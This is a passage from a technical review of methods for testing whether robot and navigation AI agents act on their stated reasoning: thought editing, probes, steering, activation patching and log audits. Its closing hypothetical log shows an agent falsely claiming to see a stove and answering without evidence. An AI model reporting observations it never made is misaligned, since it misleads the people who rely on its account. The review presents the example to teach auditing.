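Other papers cite this work for a different finding, that DeepThinkVLA is sensitive to changes in object names but not in sentence order or spatial terms. The current version, from October 2026, moves the comparison of different kinds of corruption to an appendix as background. The 47.8 points come from the newer experiment.

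*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict it. They replaced DeepThinkVLA's reasoning in 100 episodes of a related benchmark and found no clear change in the success rate. The rate was 86 per cent with the original reasoning, 89 per cent with correct reasoning, 87 per cent with the objects in the reasoning changed, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with no reasoning.

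Much of the disagreement may arise because Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the robot could rely on it when the reasoning was wrong. The choice of tasks also matters. In earlier runs by Trinh and colleagues, swapping object names in the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points on the ten tasks where only language determines the goal, but by 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets where the scene reveals more of the goal. The average drop over the four sets is about 8 points, which could easily go undetected in 100 episodes.

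The reasoning still affected the movements in the experiment by Karnik and colleagues. After the edits, 19 to 27 per cent of the gripper commands differed from those in the original run, but the changes had no clear relation to the new text's meaning. Swapping "grasp" and "release" changed fewer commands than gibberish did. An experimenter therefore has to measure both whether an edit changes the action and whether it pushes the action in the direction the new text describes.

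### Checking plans and thoughts at run time

Another approach is to make the robot's actions fit its plan while it is running. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, noticed that a robot arm could write a correct plan to pick up the soup and then pick up the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, its plans were always correct in one of their settings, and most failures came from the movements. Their method, SEAL, works in three steps:

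1. The robot writes a plan and generates ten possible sequences of movements.
2. A simulator predicts the outcome of each sequence.
3. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

SEAL succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of familiar tasks. On tasks that combined known skills in new ways, it improved on earlier methods by up to 15 per cent. When the camera angle and background changed, it succeeded in 45 per cent of tasks, more than 17 points above the next-best method.

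This check gives the plan a causal role it may not have had before. If the plan mentioned the butter instead of the soup, GPT-4o would accept different movements. The check doesn't explain why the robot wrote that plan, though. It also needs a simulator that can predict what will happen, and an exploring robot usually can't simulate the room behind a closed door.

The navigation agent in *One Agent to Guide Them All* (2026) writes and stores what it expects to find in each promising direction, such as "a hallway to a kitchen on the right". After going one way, it judges whether the view matches what it wrote. If not, it can return and try another branch. A match doesn't show that the prediction was the reason the agent chose that direction.

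The main contribution of Karnik and colleagues, a method called TRUST, checks reasoning before the robot acts on it. A separate model receives the robot's observation and the words written so far, and estimates

*V* = Pr(the finished reasoning will be correct | observation, words so far).

It learns from tens of thousands of thoughts that another model has labelled as correct or incorrect. When *V* falls below a threshold, the software takes the ten most likely next tokens and adjusts their probabilities:

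new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β(*g* − *ḡ*)).

Here *g* is the predicted log-odds of correct reasoning if the model chooses that token, *ḡ* is the average *g* over the ten tokens, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. For driving, β is 15, so the adjustment multiplies the weight of a token whose *g* is 0.1 above average by about 4.5 before the software rescales the probabilities.

On Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST agreed with the labels on 88.9 per cent of thoughts, and steering raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. Over all 888 drives it fell only from 16.2 to 15.3 per cent, which could be due to chance. Chance might also explain part of the improvement on the difficult drives, because Karnik and colleagues selected drives on which the unsteered model had performed poorly.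 But a comparison method that picked the best of four complete thoughts didn't reduce collisions on the same drives.

On DeepThinkVLA, TRUST raised the accuracy of claims about what the robot was holding from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, and of its stated choice of action from 68.8 to 85.9 per cent. Task success stayed almost the same, at 78.9 per cent before and 78.3 per cent after, so better reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Without steering, the gripper moved as stated within the next ten movements after only 9.0 per cent of thoughts about grasping or releasing something. It moved the opposite way after 14.9 per cent and did not move noticeably after the rest, though some of the thoughts may have described a later action.

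### Evidence from navigation agents

Systems that control robot arms and cars mostly reason about things their cameras can see, while an exploring agent often has to reason about rooms it hasn't entered. Several navigation studies offer evidence on whether the agent uses that reasoning, although they don't edit individual thoughts.

*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 with and without thinking before each action. Thinking improved overall performance on perception and planning but lowered success on tasks that needed precise movements, including navigation. This comparison can't show whether the agents acted on their written thoughts.

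*VLN-MME* (2025) prompted agents to reason from their history and a map. The agents often ignored both and reacted to the current view, and the prompts didn't consistently improve navigation. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) changed agents' inputs and steered their internal activity to test other causes of their moves.

A thought-editing test also needs an agent that writes its thought before it acts. *EvolveNav* (2025) uses a template with an action slot before the written reasoning, and a separate component chooses the move from the model's representation of that slot. In a standard language model, editing that reasoning would not change the current move, as with 3D-Mem's reasons. ToolEQA and Act3D write the thought first, so they are better candidates.

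### Editing "the kitchen is to the left"

The experiments on arms, cars and file systems suggest how to test the stove robot. Suppose it is standing in a hallway with an open door on each side, writes "the kitchen is to the left, so I will turn left", and makes the corresponding tool call. An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Restore the robot's input from just before the tool call, including the question, the images, the earlier thoughts and the earlier calls.
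2. Insert the original thought and generate the next tool call 200 times at the robot's usual settings, without carrying any of them out.
3. Repeat this with a paraphrase, with filler of the same length, and with a thought that puts the kitchen on the right.
4. Compare how often the robot turns left and right under each version.

The robot samples its actions, so a single right turn after the edit would be very weak evidence that the edit caused it. With 200 calls for each version, the standard error of the difference in right-turn frequency is at most 5 percentage points, so the experiment could detect a shift of 15 points fairly reliably.

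The edited version needs two forms. In both, the experimenter changes "left" to "right" in the claim about the kitchen. In the first, the experimenter keeps "so I will turn left". In the second, the experimenter deletes everything after the claim and lets the robot write the rest of its thought before it acts. Only the second form tests whether the claim influences the move through later thoughts, as the definition by Foutter and colleagues requires.

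The results might look like this:

| Thought | Left turns |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Paraphrase | 78% |
| Filler | 62% |
| Kitchen moved to the right, original plan kept | 76% |
| Kitchen moved to the right, rest of thought rewritten by the robot | 25% |

The claim about the kitchen has a large effect here, mainly because it changes the plan. After allowing for the paraphrase, moving the kitchen lowers the frequency of left turns by 53 percentage points. The filler result suggests that the robot would usually have gone left without this thought, so the thought reinforced an existing preference. If the robot had turned left about 80 per cent of the time in every version, there would be no sign that the stated reason influenced the turn.

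The experimenter should also read the new text in runs where the robot still turns left. The robot might write "but I can see tiles on the left" and change its plan back. In that case it has relied on the image over the edited claim, although the move may still depend on the revised plan. If the robot writes "turn right" and then turns left, the text hasn't controlled the move.

To test for a bypass more directly, the experimenter can keep the whole thought fixed and change the image, for example by swapping the views through the two doors. A strictly faithful robot would choose the same door as before. Most real robots would probably be influenced by both the thought and the image, and the size of the change in their choices would show how strongly the image affects them independently of the text.

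The robot should be able to go through either door. If the right-hand door were shut, we would learn little from a continued left turn about whether the robot uses its thoughts. The effect of changing a thought may depend on whether the robot can act on the new one. Trinh and colleagues examined five recordings of the task of turning on the stove, in which they had swapped the object named in the reasoning. The robot succeeded in the three where the new object wasn't in the scene and failed in the two where it was, though five recordings are only suggestive.

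Generalizing about the robot requires testing many hallways, including some where the original thought contained "right", in case the robot prefers one side. The sample size is then the number of hallways or buildings, because 200 calls from one hallway are evidence about only one decision.

Older thoughts also need testing, since some agents write a new one only occasionally. "The kitchen is to the left" may stop being true once the robot turns round. In the file task, Mouseli and Moayedi left a correct note in the history saying that a file was unlocked, then announced an event that locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when they removed its earlier notes. With both the notes and new reasoning, it moved it in 21. An experimenter could test whether an old thought is misdirecting the stove robot by deleting that thought from the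 history and resampling the current move.

### Editing "I have seen enough"

The same method works for testing the decision to stop. At a step where the robot writes "I have seen enough" and answers, the experimenter changes the sentence to "I have not seen enough yet" and counts how often the next tool call is an answer instead of a movement. At a step where the robot kept searching, the experimenter makes the opposite change. The experimenter keeps the images and the number of remaining steps fixed, because a robot that is about to run out of steps may answer regardless of what it has written.

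"I have seen enough" nearly states the decision to stop. If editing that sentence changes the robot's tool call, the call follows the stated decision, but the experiment hasn't shown what led to that decision. The experimenter should therefore also edit the evidence, changing "the knobs all point up" to "I can't see the knobs from here", and let the robot write the rest. If it then writes that it needs a closer look and moves forward, the claim about the knobs influenced the stop. If it still writes "I have seen enough", that claim probably wasn't the reason.

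A small change in how often the robot chooses to stop can matter because it makes that choice at every step. With a 5 per cent chance of stopping each time, it will take 20 decisions on average to stop, compared with fewer than 7 at 15 per cent. The experimenter should also record the answers separately from the stops, since the edit about the knobs could change the answer from "off" to "on" without making the robot search any longer.

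If an agent uses a separate rule to decide when to stop, editing a thought can affect that decision only if the rule takes the edited thought as input. For example, the edit can't affect when MemoryEQA stops if its confidence query doesn't include the thought.

The experimenter should run the test both where the knobs are visible and where they are hidden. Suppose the sentence "I have seen enough" raises the frequency of answering from 10 to 70 per cent in both places. The sentence would then strongly influence when the robot stops, and could end the search even when the robot had never seen the knobs.

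## Reading decisions from inside the model

Many single-model agents go straight from images to an action without writing any thoughts that an experimenter could edit, so evidence about their reasons has to come from the numbers the model computes in between. A VLM processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands, for every image patch and word. The model uses these numbers, called activations, to compute the next layer's activations and eventually the action.

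### Probes, attribution and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes the usual recipe for robots. The researchers run recorded episodes through the model, save the activations from each layer, pair them with labels for the fact of interest, and fit a linear function. A probe for "the stove is in view" might be

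P(stove in view) = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*),

where *z* is the list of activations, σ converts any number to a probability, and training sets *w* and *b*. The robot's own model stays the same. If the probe works on new episodes, the activations contain information about whether the stove is in view. The robot may still make no use of it, just as a photograph of a kitchen may show the time on a clock that nobody reads.

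Input attribution scores each image region or word by how much it affects a particular output. The direct method is to blur a region or delete a word, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in the input. This takes less computation but can be misleading about the effects of larger changes. If blurring a stove changes the agent's action, the action depends on that part of the image, but the test doesn't show what information the model used from it.

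Masking and steering change the model's activations. To mask some activations, researchers replace them with a constant, such as their average. If the robot then starts or stops noticing walls, those activations normally affect its behaviour. To steer a model, researchers shift its activations in a chosen direction. If the behaviour changes, that direction can influence the robot's actions, but the shift may be much larger than any in an ordinary run.

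### iSEE and the units that mattered

In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) applied probes and masking to navigation agents with a system called iSEE. The agents are small networks without a language model, and each has 512 memory units that carry information from one step to the next. Some search for an object, and others head for a point whose distance and direction they receive from a sensor.

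The researchers made the agents follow routes that a person had chosen, with deliberate collisions and repeat visits, because a capable agent's own routes contain few such events. They then trained probes to predict facts from the simulator. The probes were sets of decision trees, which can detect more complicated patterns than a linear function can.

For the better object-searching agent, the probes could partly predict whether the target was visible, whether the agent had visited a place before, and whether the space ahead was reachable. They scored 0.75 on reachability, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They predicted the agent's distance from its starting point, a measure of progress, no better than probes of an untrained network did, although probes of the point-seeking agents did beat that baseline.

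In the point-seeking task, probes could predict reachable space even from networks with no training on the task. The sensor and the image features already provided this information, so a successful probe didn't show that the agent had learned anything about obstacles.

Dwivedi and colleagues next scored each unit's contribution to the probes with Shapley values, a method of dividing credit that can also be applied to AlphaNav's route and stop errors. They warn that a high score doesn't imply causality, so they also masked the high-scoring units. In the object-searching agent, masking ten units linked to target visibility made routes much less efficient, while masking 50 random units had no significant effect. Masking units linked to reachable space also made routes less efficient but increased success, possibly because the agent explored more.

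Masking up to 50 units linked to reachable space made almost no difference in the point-seeking agent. The agent may not have used this information, or other units may also have encoded it.

Masking the 50 units most useful for predicting progress (distance from the start) reduced the point-seeking agent's success almost to zero. But six of these units were also among the most useful for predicting distance to the target, and masking just those six caused a drastic drop. The agent probably relied on the remaining distance to the target, and the probe's label for these units was misleading. The paper's abstract refers to masking individual neurons, but these results come from masking groups.

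A failed probe can also mislead. In *LCLA* (2026), a navigation model learns to reproduce the internal state of a teacher that has exact information about the scene. Linear probes recovered the goal's position almost perfectly from the teacher's state and almost not at all from the model's. Yet when the researchers passed both states to the same action component, the actions agreed on steering direction 84.3 per cent of the time. The model's state evidently contained something useful for steering, in a form that the linear probes for position couldn't detect.

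### What four route-following models respond to

The September 2026 study *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* covers much larger agents. A team based mainly at the University of Technology Nuremberg tested four route-following models built on VLMs: CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA. Their main attribution method, the Interventional Significance Score, blurs parts of an image or changes words in the instruction and measures how far the predicted path moves:

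δ = (1/*h*) Σⱼ [MSE(*p*ⱼ, *p̃*ⱼ) + λ · angle(φⱼ, φ̃ⱼ)].

Here *p*ⱼ and φⱼ are the robot's position and heading after the *j*th of *h* predicted actions, and a tilde marks their values after the change. MSE is the mean squared difference, and λ balances turning against forward movement. A region's score is the average δ over all the changes that included it.

For 200 decisions, the team marked the parts of the image a person would consider important for the next action. They then measured what share of each model's most influential 1 per cent of pixels fell inside the marked areas. This ranged from 48 per cent for NaVILA to 66 per cent for CorrectNav. For the top 10 per cent of pixels, the range was 42 to 55 per cent. The team concludes that the models are about as sensitive to things people consider irrelevant as to things they consider relevant.

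These shares are better than chance, but it is hard to say by how much. A random heatmap would score the fraction of the image that the team marked. The results for the top half of pixels imply that this fraction averages at least 20 per cent, and it could be much higher.

The team also deleted one, three or five words at a time from the instructions in 100 samples. In the example heatmaps for CorrectNav, the path was especially sensitive to verbs in the current part of the route, such as "stop", and to words for places, such as "vestibule" and "kitchen", even when the kitchen was far away. These are selected examples, and the overall results are less clear. In 51 per cent of cases, CorrectNav's most influential word was in the part of the instruction that people had marked as relevant. For NaVILA, the figure was 34 per cent. In 48 per cent of cases, no deletion had any effect on AwareVLN,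 perhaps because the model could infer the missing words from the rest.

An input can strongly affect one move without being essential to the run. CorrectNav's predicted actions were quite sensitive to blurring its older images, but when it had to navigate with 90 per cent of its visual memory blurred, its success rate fell only from 56 to 36 per cent. AwareVLN's individual actions were less sensitive, yet its success rate fell from 58 to 16 per cent. An image that a heatmap highlights for a single left turn may therefore not have been important to reaching the goal.

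The heatmaps are also harder to interpret for some outputs. Token Activation Map, another method the team tried, could locate a door or a staircase when the output contained that word. For "move forward", it highlighted scattered areas, since no single object corresponds to that action.

### What steering changed

To steer DualVLN, the Nuremberg team used a technique that Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, had applied to robot arms. Part of each layer produces its output as a sum,

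output = Σᵢ *z*ᵢ *v*ᵢ,

in which each neuron *i* has a fixed vector *v*ᵢ and an activation *z*ᵢ that depends on the input. Comparing *v*ᵢ with the model's vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. If these include "slow" and similar words, researchers can label the neuron "slow", hold its activation at a high value and observe the robot.

In simulation, keeping the activation of "fast" neurons high produced arm movements on average 27.73 per cent larger than doing the same with "slow" neurons. On a physical arm, "slow" and "low" neurons had the expected effects, but "fast" and "high" ones made little difference. Häon and colleagues also found that a vector's meaning can differ between models and tasks, so its label is only a guess until someone tests it on the robot being used.

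DualVLN was trained to output arrows rather than the words "left" and "right", but it still had neurons associated with those words. Raising the "left" neurons and lowering the "right" ones increased left moves by 7.8 per cent and reduced right moves by 3.0 per cent. Raising "forward" and lowering "turn" reduced left moves by 19.3 per cent but right moves by only 0.8 per cent. The test covered five episodes, so these figures are rough. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would make them more convincing.

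The second steering experiment is stronger. AwareVLN sometimes writes out its reasoning before acting, but it did so less often after the team replaced its usual camera with a low-mounted fisheye camera. The rate fell from 12 to 3 per cent. The team averaged the model's activations when it was about to reason and when it was about to act directly, and took the difference *d*. They then added a multiple of *d* to the activations *h* at the first output token:

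*h*′ = *h* + α*d*.

The model reasoned in 55 per cent of cases with α at 1 and in all cases with α at 4. Random directions left the rate at 3 per cent or lower, so the effect depended on this particular direction.

On a real robot, the same kind of steering raised success from 37.2 to 74.4 per cent. An operator watched the robot and switched the steering on after it took a wrong branch or got stuck in a loop. The percentages are consistent with 43 trials, in which the robot succeeded 16 times without help and recovered in 16 of the 27 others. Some of those recoveries might have happened if the operator had let the robot try again or steered it in a random direction, so the experiment doesn't show how much the added reasoning contributed.

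### Information the agent has but doesn't use

The Nuremberg study's introduction points out that an agent that fails may have encoded the information it needed without using it to choose an action. For example, the stove robot's activations might indicate that the stove is in view while the robot drives past the kitchen. Training it on more images of stoves would then help less than training it to act on the information it already has.

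The AwareVLN result partly fits this idea, because the model could still reason with the new camera but usually didn't until the team steered it. But the result concerns an ability rather than a fact, such as where the kitchen is. The team didn't train probes to read facts from failed runs, so the idea remains a possibility for facts.

In *EdgeVLN*, Jonna, Namgung and colleagues (2026) used a route-following model's activations to decide when a robot should stop. They left the model unchanged and trained a small network to estimate, from the layer-24 activations, how close the robot was to its goal. They set the training target to zero once the robot had passed its closest point to the goal. The software stops the robot when the estimate has peaked and started to fall.

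The added network raised success from 57.31 to 58.02 per cent over 1,839 episodes. It corrected 26 failed episodes and caused 13 successful ones to fail. Networks that read only the image features lowered success, so the language model's activations seem to contain something more useful for stopping. But the gain is small, and Jonna and colleagues call it an upper bound because they chose the thresholds on the test episodes. Without the added network, the robot came close enough to the goal at some point in 64.11 per cent of episodes, so the network achieved only about a tenth of the gain possible from better stopping. The network also compares activations over many steps, so it may have computed some of the information itself.

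Alternatively, the information inside the model may be wrong. *Verify then Steer* (2026) estimates how far along the instruction a route-following agent is from its attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to a new activation. If the instruction has *K* parts and part *j* receives a share *p*ⱼ of the attention, the estimate is

μ = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ (*j* − 1)/(*K* − 1).

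Suppose an instruction has four parts and they receive 10, 10, 20 and 60 per cent of the attention. Then μ is about 0.77, and the agent is attending mostly to the final part, perhaps "stop near the sink". If it has covered only 30 per cent of the distance, it may be about to stop too early. In the paper, failed runs had covered less distance than successful ones at similar values of μ. Misplaced attention could plausibly explain some early stops, but this correlation doesn't show that it caused them.

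### Predicting whether a run will succeed

In *From Actions to Understanding* (April 2026), Kaur, Padhi and colleagues trained probes to detect when an agent is heading for failure. Their agent, based on Llama-2-7B, works in ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, which describe simulated rooms and objects in text. It receives no images, so the results don't show whether the method would work on an agent that has to interpret what it sees.

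The researchers first needed a label for each step, because a run that fails may contain many good steps. They proceeded as follows:

1. From each step, they let the agent play out several possible continuations and averaged the final rewards.
2. They used conformal prediction, the method behind Explore-EQA's stopping rule, to compare this average with those from known successful and failing steps.
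3. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and step number to predict the label from the activations.

Suppose a step's average reward is 0.7 and both thresholds are set at 10 per cent. If 40 per cent of known successful steps have a reward of 0.7 or lower, the step is compatible with success. If only 3 per cent of known failing steps have a reward of 0.7 or higher, the step is unlikely to be a failing one, so the software labels it a success. The method limits the chance of mislabelling a successful step to 10 per cent, and the chance of mislabelling a failing step to 10 per cent. Steps compatible with both groups, or with neither, get no label.

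In the layers reported, the probes were 83 to 100 per cent accurate on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task, 50 to 100 per cent on unfamiliar kinds, and 60 to 95 per cent in ALFWorld. The test sets seem to have been small. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5 per cent, which is consistent with 20 examples per step. With that many examples, an accuracy of 75 per cent would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

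The probes were most accurate at the second step, at 95 to 100 per cent. The agent has hardly done anything by then, since at the first step it only acknowledges its instructions. The probes may therefore be partly detecting which tasks are difficult, not just whether the agent is going wrong. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task would help to separate the two.

Kaur and colleagues also steered the ScienceWorld agent towards "success" once, at the third step, which improved its accuracy by 1.1 per cent. So the direction may have some influence on what the agent does, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the probes' accuracy might suggest.

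### Sparse autoencoders and activation patching

A probe can only find information that researchers thought to label. Inspecting neurons one by one doesn't solve this because of superposition. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a model represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so it spreads each quantity over several numbers that also carry parts of other quantities.

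A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large set of directions *d*ᵢ, called features, and approximates each list of activations *x* as a combination of a few of them:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ.

Almost all the strengths *f*ᵢ(*x*) are zero for any given input. The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers have to work out what each feature represents by checking when it is active and what happens when they change it.

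In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) identified recurring events in robot arms' movements, such as a grasp or a release, and ranked features by whether their activity changed at those moments. In a model called OpenVLA, switching off the top-ranked features one at a time lowered average success by 19.2 percentage points, while switching off random features raised it by 0.7 points. Switching off features that were simply very active had much smaller effects, so the timing helped to identify features that affect success.

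The method didn't give the features clear meanings. Switching off a feature chosen for one task harmed other tasks about as much as that one, so the features probably represent movements that many tasks share. The results also varied greatly between models and between parts of the same model. For an exploring robot, the method might identify events such as reaching a doorway or turning back. But it finds events only through movement, so it would miss the moment when a robot recognised the stove without changing course.

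In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) used activation patching to study how instructions affect robot arms. They ran a model on a correct instruction and on an altered one, for example with "left" changed to "right". They then repeated the altered run with one layer's activations copied in from the correct run. If this changed the error in the predicted action, that layer carried information that affected the action.

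Patching every layer takes many runs, so researchers often use a gradient approximation called attribution patching. By this measure, changing direction words had the largest effects in the early layers of both models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The approximation agreed closely with actual patching in GR00T (a correlation of 0.946) but hardly at all in π0.5 (0.089), where it had the wrong sign for direction words. The finding about direction words is therefore much more reliable for GR00T. A gradient-based explanation that works for one model needs checking on another.

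In GR00T, changing a direction word changed the action a lot but the overall pattern of activations relatively little. In both models, replacing an object's name with the name of something absent from the scene had less effect than one might expect. These experiments show that words influence the action, but not that the robot would correctly follow the altered instruction, because Wulff and Cangelosi compared every action with the original demonstration.

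### Explaining one particular stop

Most of these results are averages over many decisions, whereas the owner of the stove robot wants to know about one. A probe is unreliable for this purpose even when it is accurate on average. Suppose a probe for "goal reached" is right on 90 per cent of steps at the goal and 90 per cent of steps elsewhere, and the robot is at the goal in 5 per cent of steps. Only about a third of the probe's positive results would be correct. If the probe gives a positive result in an empty hallway, the model may have misjudged where it is, or the probe may be wrong.

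Attribution applies more directly to a single decision. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example instruction "walk past the pool table, then stop in front of the television". The evidence for stopping may be in a recent image instead of the current one, and older images still show the pool table. For the action the robot chose, the paper's method combines attention with gradients to score each pairing of an instruction word with an image patch. It then gives more weight to earlier images that relate to the same part of the instruction.

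An existing method produced heatmaps that were 96.8 per cent similar across different stages of the route, so they could hardly explain why the robot turned at one point and stopped at another. The new method's heatmaps were 57.4 per cent similar. Heatmaps can vary without being faithful explanations, so Yao and colleagues also masked the highlighted regions and measured how much less likely the chosen action became, compared with masking random regions. Masking the new method's regions had a clearly larger effect than masking those of the best alternative on one benchmark, but the effects were almost equal on the other.

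In one failed run, the robot should have passed a stove on its way into the dining room, but it turned towards the stove instead. Attribution was strong for "stove" and weak for "passing by", which suggests that the robot found the right object but neglected the instruction to pass it. To test this, an investigator could make "passing by" more prominent in the instruction and check whether the robot then went past the stove.

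Activation patching can also measure how much particular activations affect a decision. Suppose the stove robot gives STOP a probability of 0.80 at the kitchen door, but only 0.20 after an investigator edits the stove out of its images. The investigator runs the edited images again, but copies in one layer's original activations for the image patches where the stove had been. If the probability of STOP rises to 0.70, those activations restore five-sixths of the difference, so most of the stove's effect on this stop can pass through them. The investigator could next remove a direction that a probe links to the knobs from the original run. If STOP became much less likely, and removing random directions of the same size had little effect, that would be good evidence that the robot had used information about the knobs.

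The methods need different kinds of access:

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring regions or deleting words | Inputs and outputs | Many reruns |
| Gradient attribution | Weights and gradients | Checks by masking or patching |
| Probe | Activations | Labelled steps from many episodes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A large set of recordings, then tests of each feature |
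| Masking, steering or patching | Ability to change activations during a run | Comparison with random changes |

If a robot sends its images to a commercial model over the internet, its owner can normally use only the first method, while the company that runs the model could use all of them. Researchers outside such companies mostly work with open models such as NaVILA and OpenVLA. The differences between π0.5 and GR00T suggest that these researchers should be cautious about applying their findings to closed models.

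## What tool-call logs can and cannot establish

People whose robots rely on a commercial model can't inspect the model's activations, but they can usually record its inputs and outputs. This episode log may be the only evidence left after a run. With a good log, they can answer most questions about what the robot did, but far fewer about why.

### What ToolEQA records

ToolEQA, the agent that calls its tools through code, leaves a fairly typical log. Zhai and colleagues divide the agent into three parts. A planner reads the question once, before the robot moves, and writes a plan *p* that splits the task into smaller goals. At each step *i*, a controller writes a thought *t*ᵢ and code *c*ᵢ. An executor then runs the code and returns an observation *o*ᵢ. The controller's choice is

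(*t*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) = arg max P(*t*, *c* | *Q*, *S*, *h*ᵢ, *p*),

where *Q* is the question, *S* is the scene, and *h*ᵢ contains the thoughts, code and observations from all earlier steps. The agent learns about *S* only through what its tools return. There are six of them:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| GoNextPoint | Moves the robot in a given direction and returns a new image |
| ObjectLocation2D | Returns boxes around objects in an image |
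| ObjectLocation3D | Returns the 3D boxes and centre coordinates of objects in the scene |
| ObjectCrop | Cuts objects out of an image |
| VisualQA | Answers a question about an image |
| FinalAnswer | Gives the final answer |

(An appendix lists a seventh, SegmentInstance, which outlines individual objects.)

Because the agent writes code, some of its answers are easy to check. To decide whether a desk chair or a coffee table has the smaller volume, for example, the agent locates both objects, gets their sizes and compares them in Python, so anyone with the log can redo the arithmetic. But the sizes come from a detection model, and VisualQA's replies come from a model that interprets the image. An "observation" in this log can therefore be another model's output, which an auditor also has to check.

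### The fields an auditor needs

A thought, a call and a result are not enough to reconstruct a decision. For each step, the log should contain the following:

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt | Which instructions, earlier thoughts and earlier images did the model receive? |
| Image | Was the stove in view? |
| Pose before and after the call | Where was the robot, and did it move? |
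| Candidate moves | What else could it have done? |
| Scores | How close was the choice? |
| Sampling settings | How much could chance have affected the choice? |
| Model and software version | Would the same query still reach the same system? |
| Thought | What reason did the agent give, and did it come before the call? |
| Call and its arguments | What did the agent request? |
| Result | What did the software do and return? |
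| Stop test | Which threshold, check or call ended the run? |

A single-model agent has no list of scored candidates, so those two fields can contain only the output probabilities, if the provider reveals them.

The exact prompt matters because an image can be on disk without being in the model's input. *Embodied Agents Take Control* gave general-purpose models two tools for route following, one to return a camera image and one to carry out a list of movements. With one version of the software around a Claude model, an episode of 25 model calls used 328,000 input tokens because the software resent the full image history with every call. A later version, with a newer Claude model, used 80,000 tokens for the same episode and number of calls, which suggests it sent much less. An auditor who finds a saved picture of the stove from step 2 can't assume the model still had it in its input at step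 20.

Versions are also easy to lose track of. One vendor's program updated itself during the same study, so the researchers recorded its version for every run and later stopped it from updating. The results labeled GPT-5.6 come from a variant called GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers' accounts didn't offer plain GPT-5.6.

Tool-call logs can contain very little written reasoning. At its default setting, GPT-6-Astra averaged 55 tokens per call, including 8 reasoning tokens, and carried out an average of 3.7 movements per call. The software also kept summaries of the reasoning. The log probably contains no separate reason for a particular movement, such as the third of four in one call.

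### What a log proves and what it only suggests

A complete log can prove that the agent made a call, which text came before it, and which image the software returned. The image usually shows whether the stove was in view. The reason for the call is much harder to establish, because the model produced the thought too, and the editing experiments on arms and cars show that a thought may have little influence on the action that follows.

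*How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* separates the model's stated judgements from the software's records and from the receipts for completed movements. This matters because the software can overrule the model. In one episode, the model correctly noted that the robot had finished turning at a bedroom doorway but hadn't yet gone through, and the robot kept rotating. The records show that the software had ruled out the heading at step 35 after a failed attempt, and that it blocked forward movement at step 60 because the depth reading was only 0.205 metres. Someone who read only the model's stated judgements would probably have blamed the model. Even the full record doesn't show whether the robot could have got through if the software had let it try.

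The study also audited whether the saved evidence supported the model's identification of the final destination in 50 episodes. The evidence supported its identification of the type of object or room in 33 episodes, but of the particular one the instruction meant in only 18. In the other 32, one identification was inconsistent with the reference route and 31 couldn't be assessed, largely because many robots never reached the destination or didn't get a clear view of it. These 31 cases don't show that the model misidentified the destination. The model labelled some judgements "supported", and the audit treated these labels as claims to check.

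The order of log entries also limits what can count as a reason for an action. In another episode, later views led the model to confirm that an earlier turn had matched the instruction. The confirmation is evidence that the turn was right, but it came too late to be the reason the robot turned.

### Auditing "Is the stove off?"

Suppose a robot with ToolEQA's tools produces this log. The second column describes the latest stored image at the time of each thought.

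| Step | Latest image | Thought | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hallway, door on the left | "The kitchen may be through that door." | GoNextPoint("turn left") | New image |
| 2 | Doorway with tiles beyond it | "Tiles suggest a kitchen." | GoNextPoint("move forward") | New image |
| 3 | Fridge and counter | "The stove is probably past the fridge." | GoNextPoint("move forward") | New image |
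| 4 | Fridge and counter | "I have a clear view of the stove, and the knobs all point up." | VisualQA("Is the stove off?") | "Yes" |
| 5 | Fridge and counter | "The stove is off." | FinalAnswer("off") | Run ends |

The thoughts and results make sense on their own, and someone who read only those would have no reason to doubt the answer. An auditor with the full log could run these checks:

| Check | Finding | Conclusion it permits |
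|---|---|---|
| Describe the step 4 image before reading the thought | No stove | The claim of a clear view is false |
| Inspect every other image in the prompt for step 4 | No stove | The robot wasn't relying on an earlier view |
| Compare the poses before and after the call at step 3 | No change | The robot didn't move forward |
| Send the VisualQA query 20 times with a picture of a blank wall | "Yes" 18 times | The tool's "Yes" is poor evidence about the stove |
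| Look for a stop test | Only the call to FinalAnswer | No rule required a view of the stove |
| Check the real stove | Off | The answer was correct but ungrounded |

The auditor should describe the image before reading the thought, because someone who expects a stove may see one that isn't there. A second person or an object detector should also check the image, since a flat electric hob can look like part of the counter. If a 3D scan of the home exists, the auditor can also calculate from the robot's pose whether the stove was within the camera's field of view and whether anything hid it.

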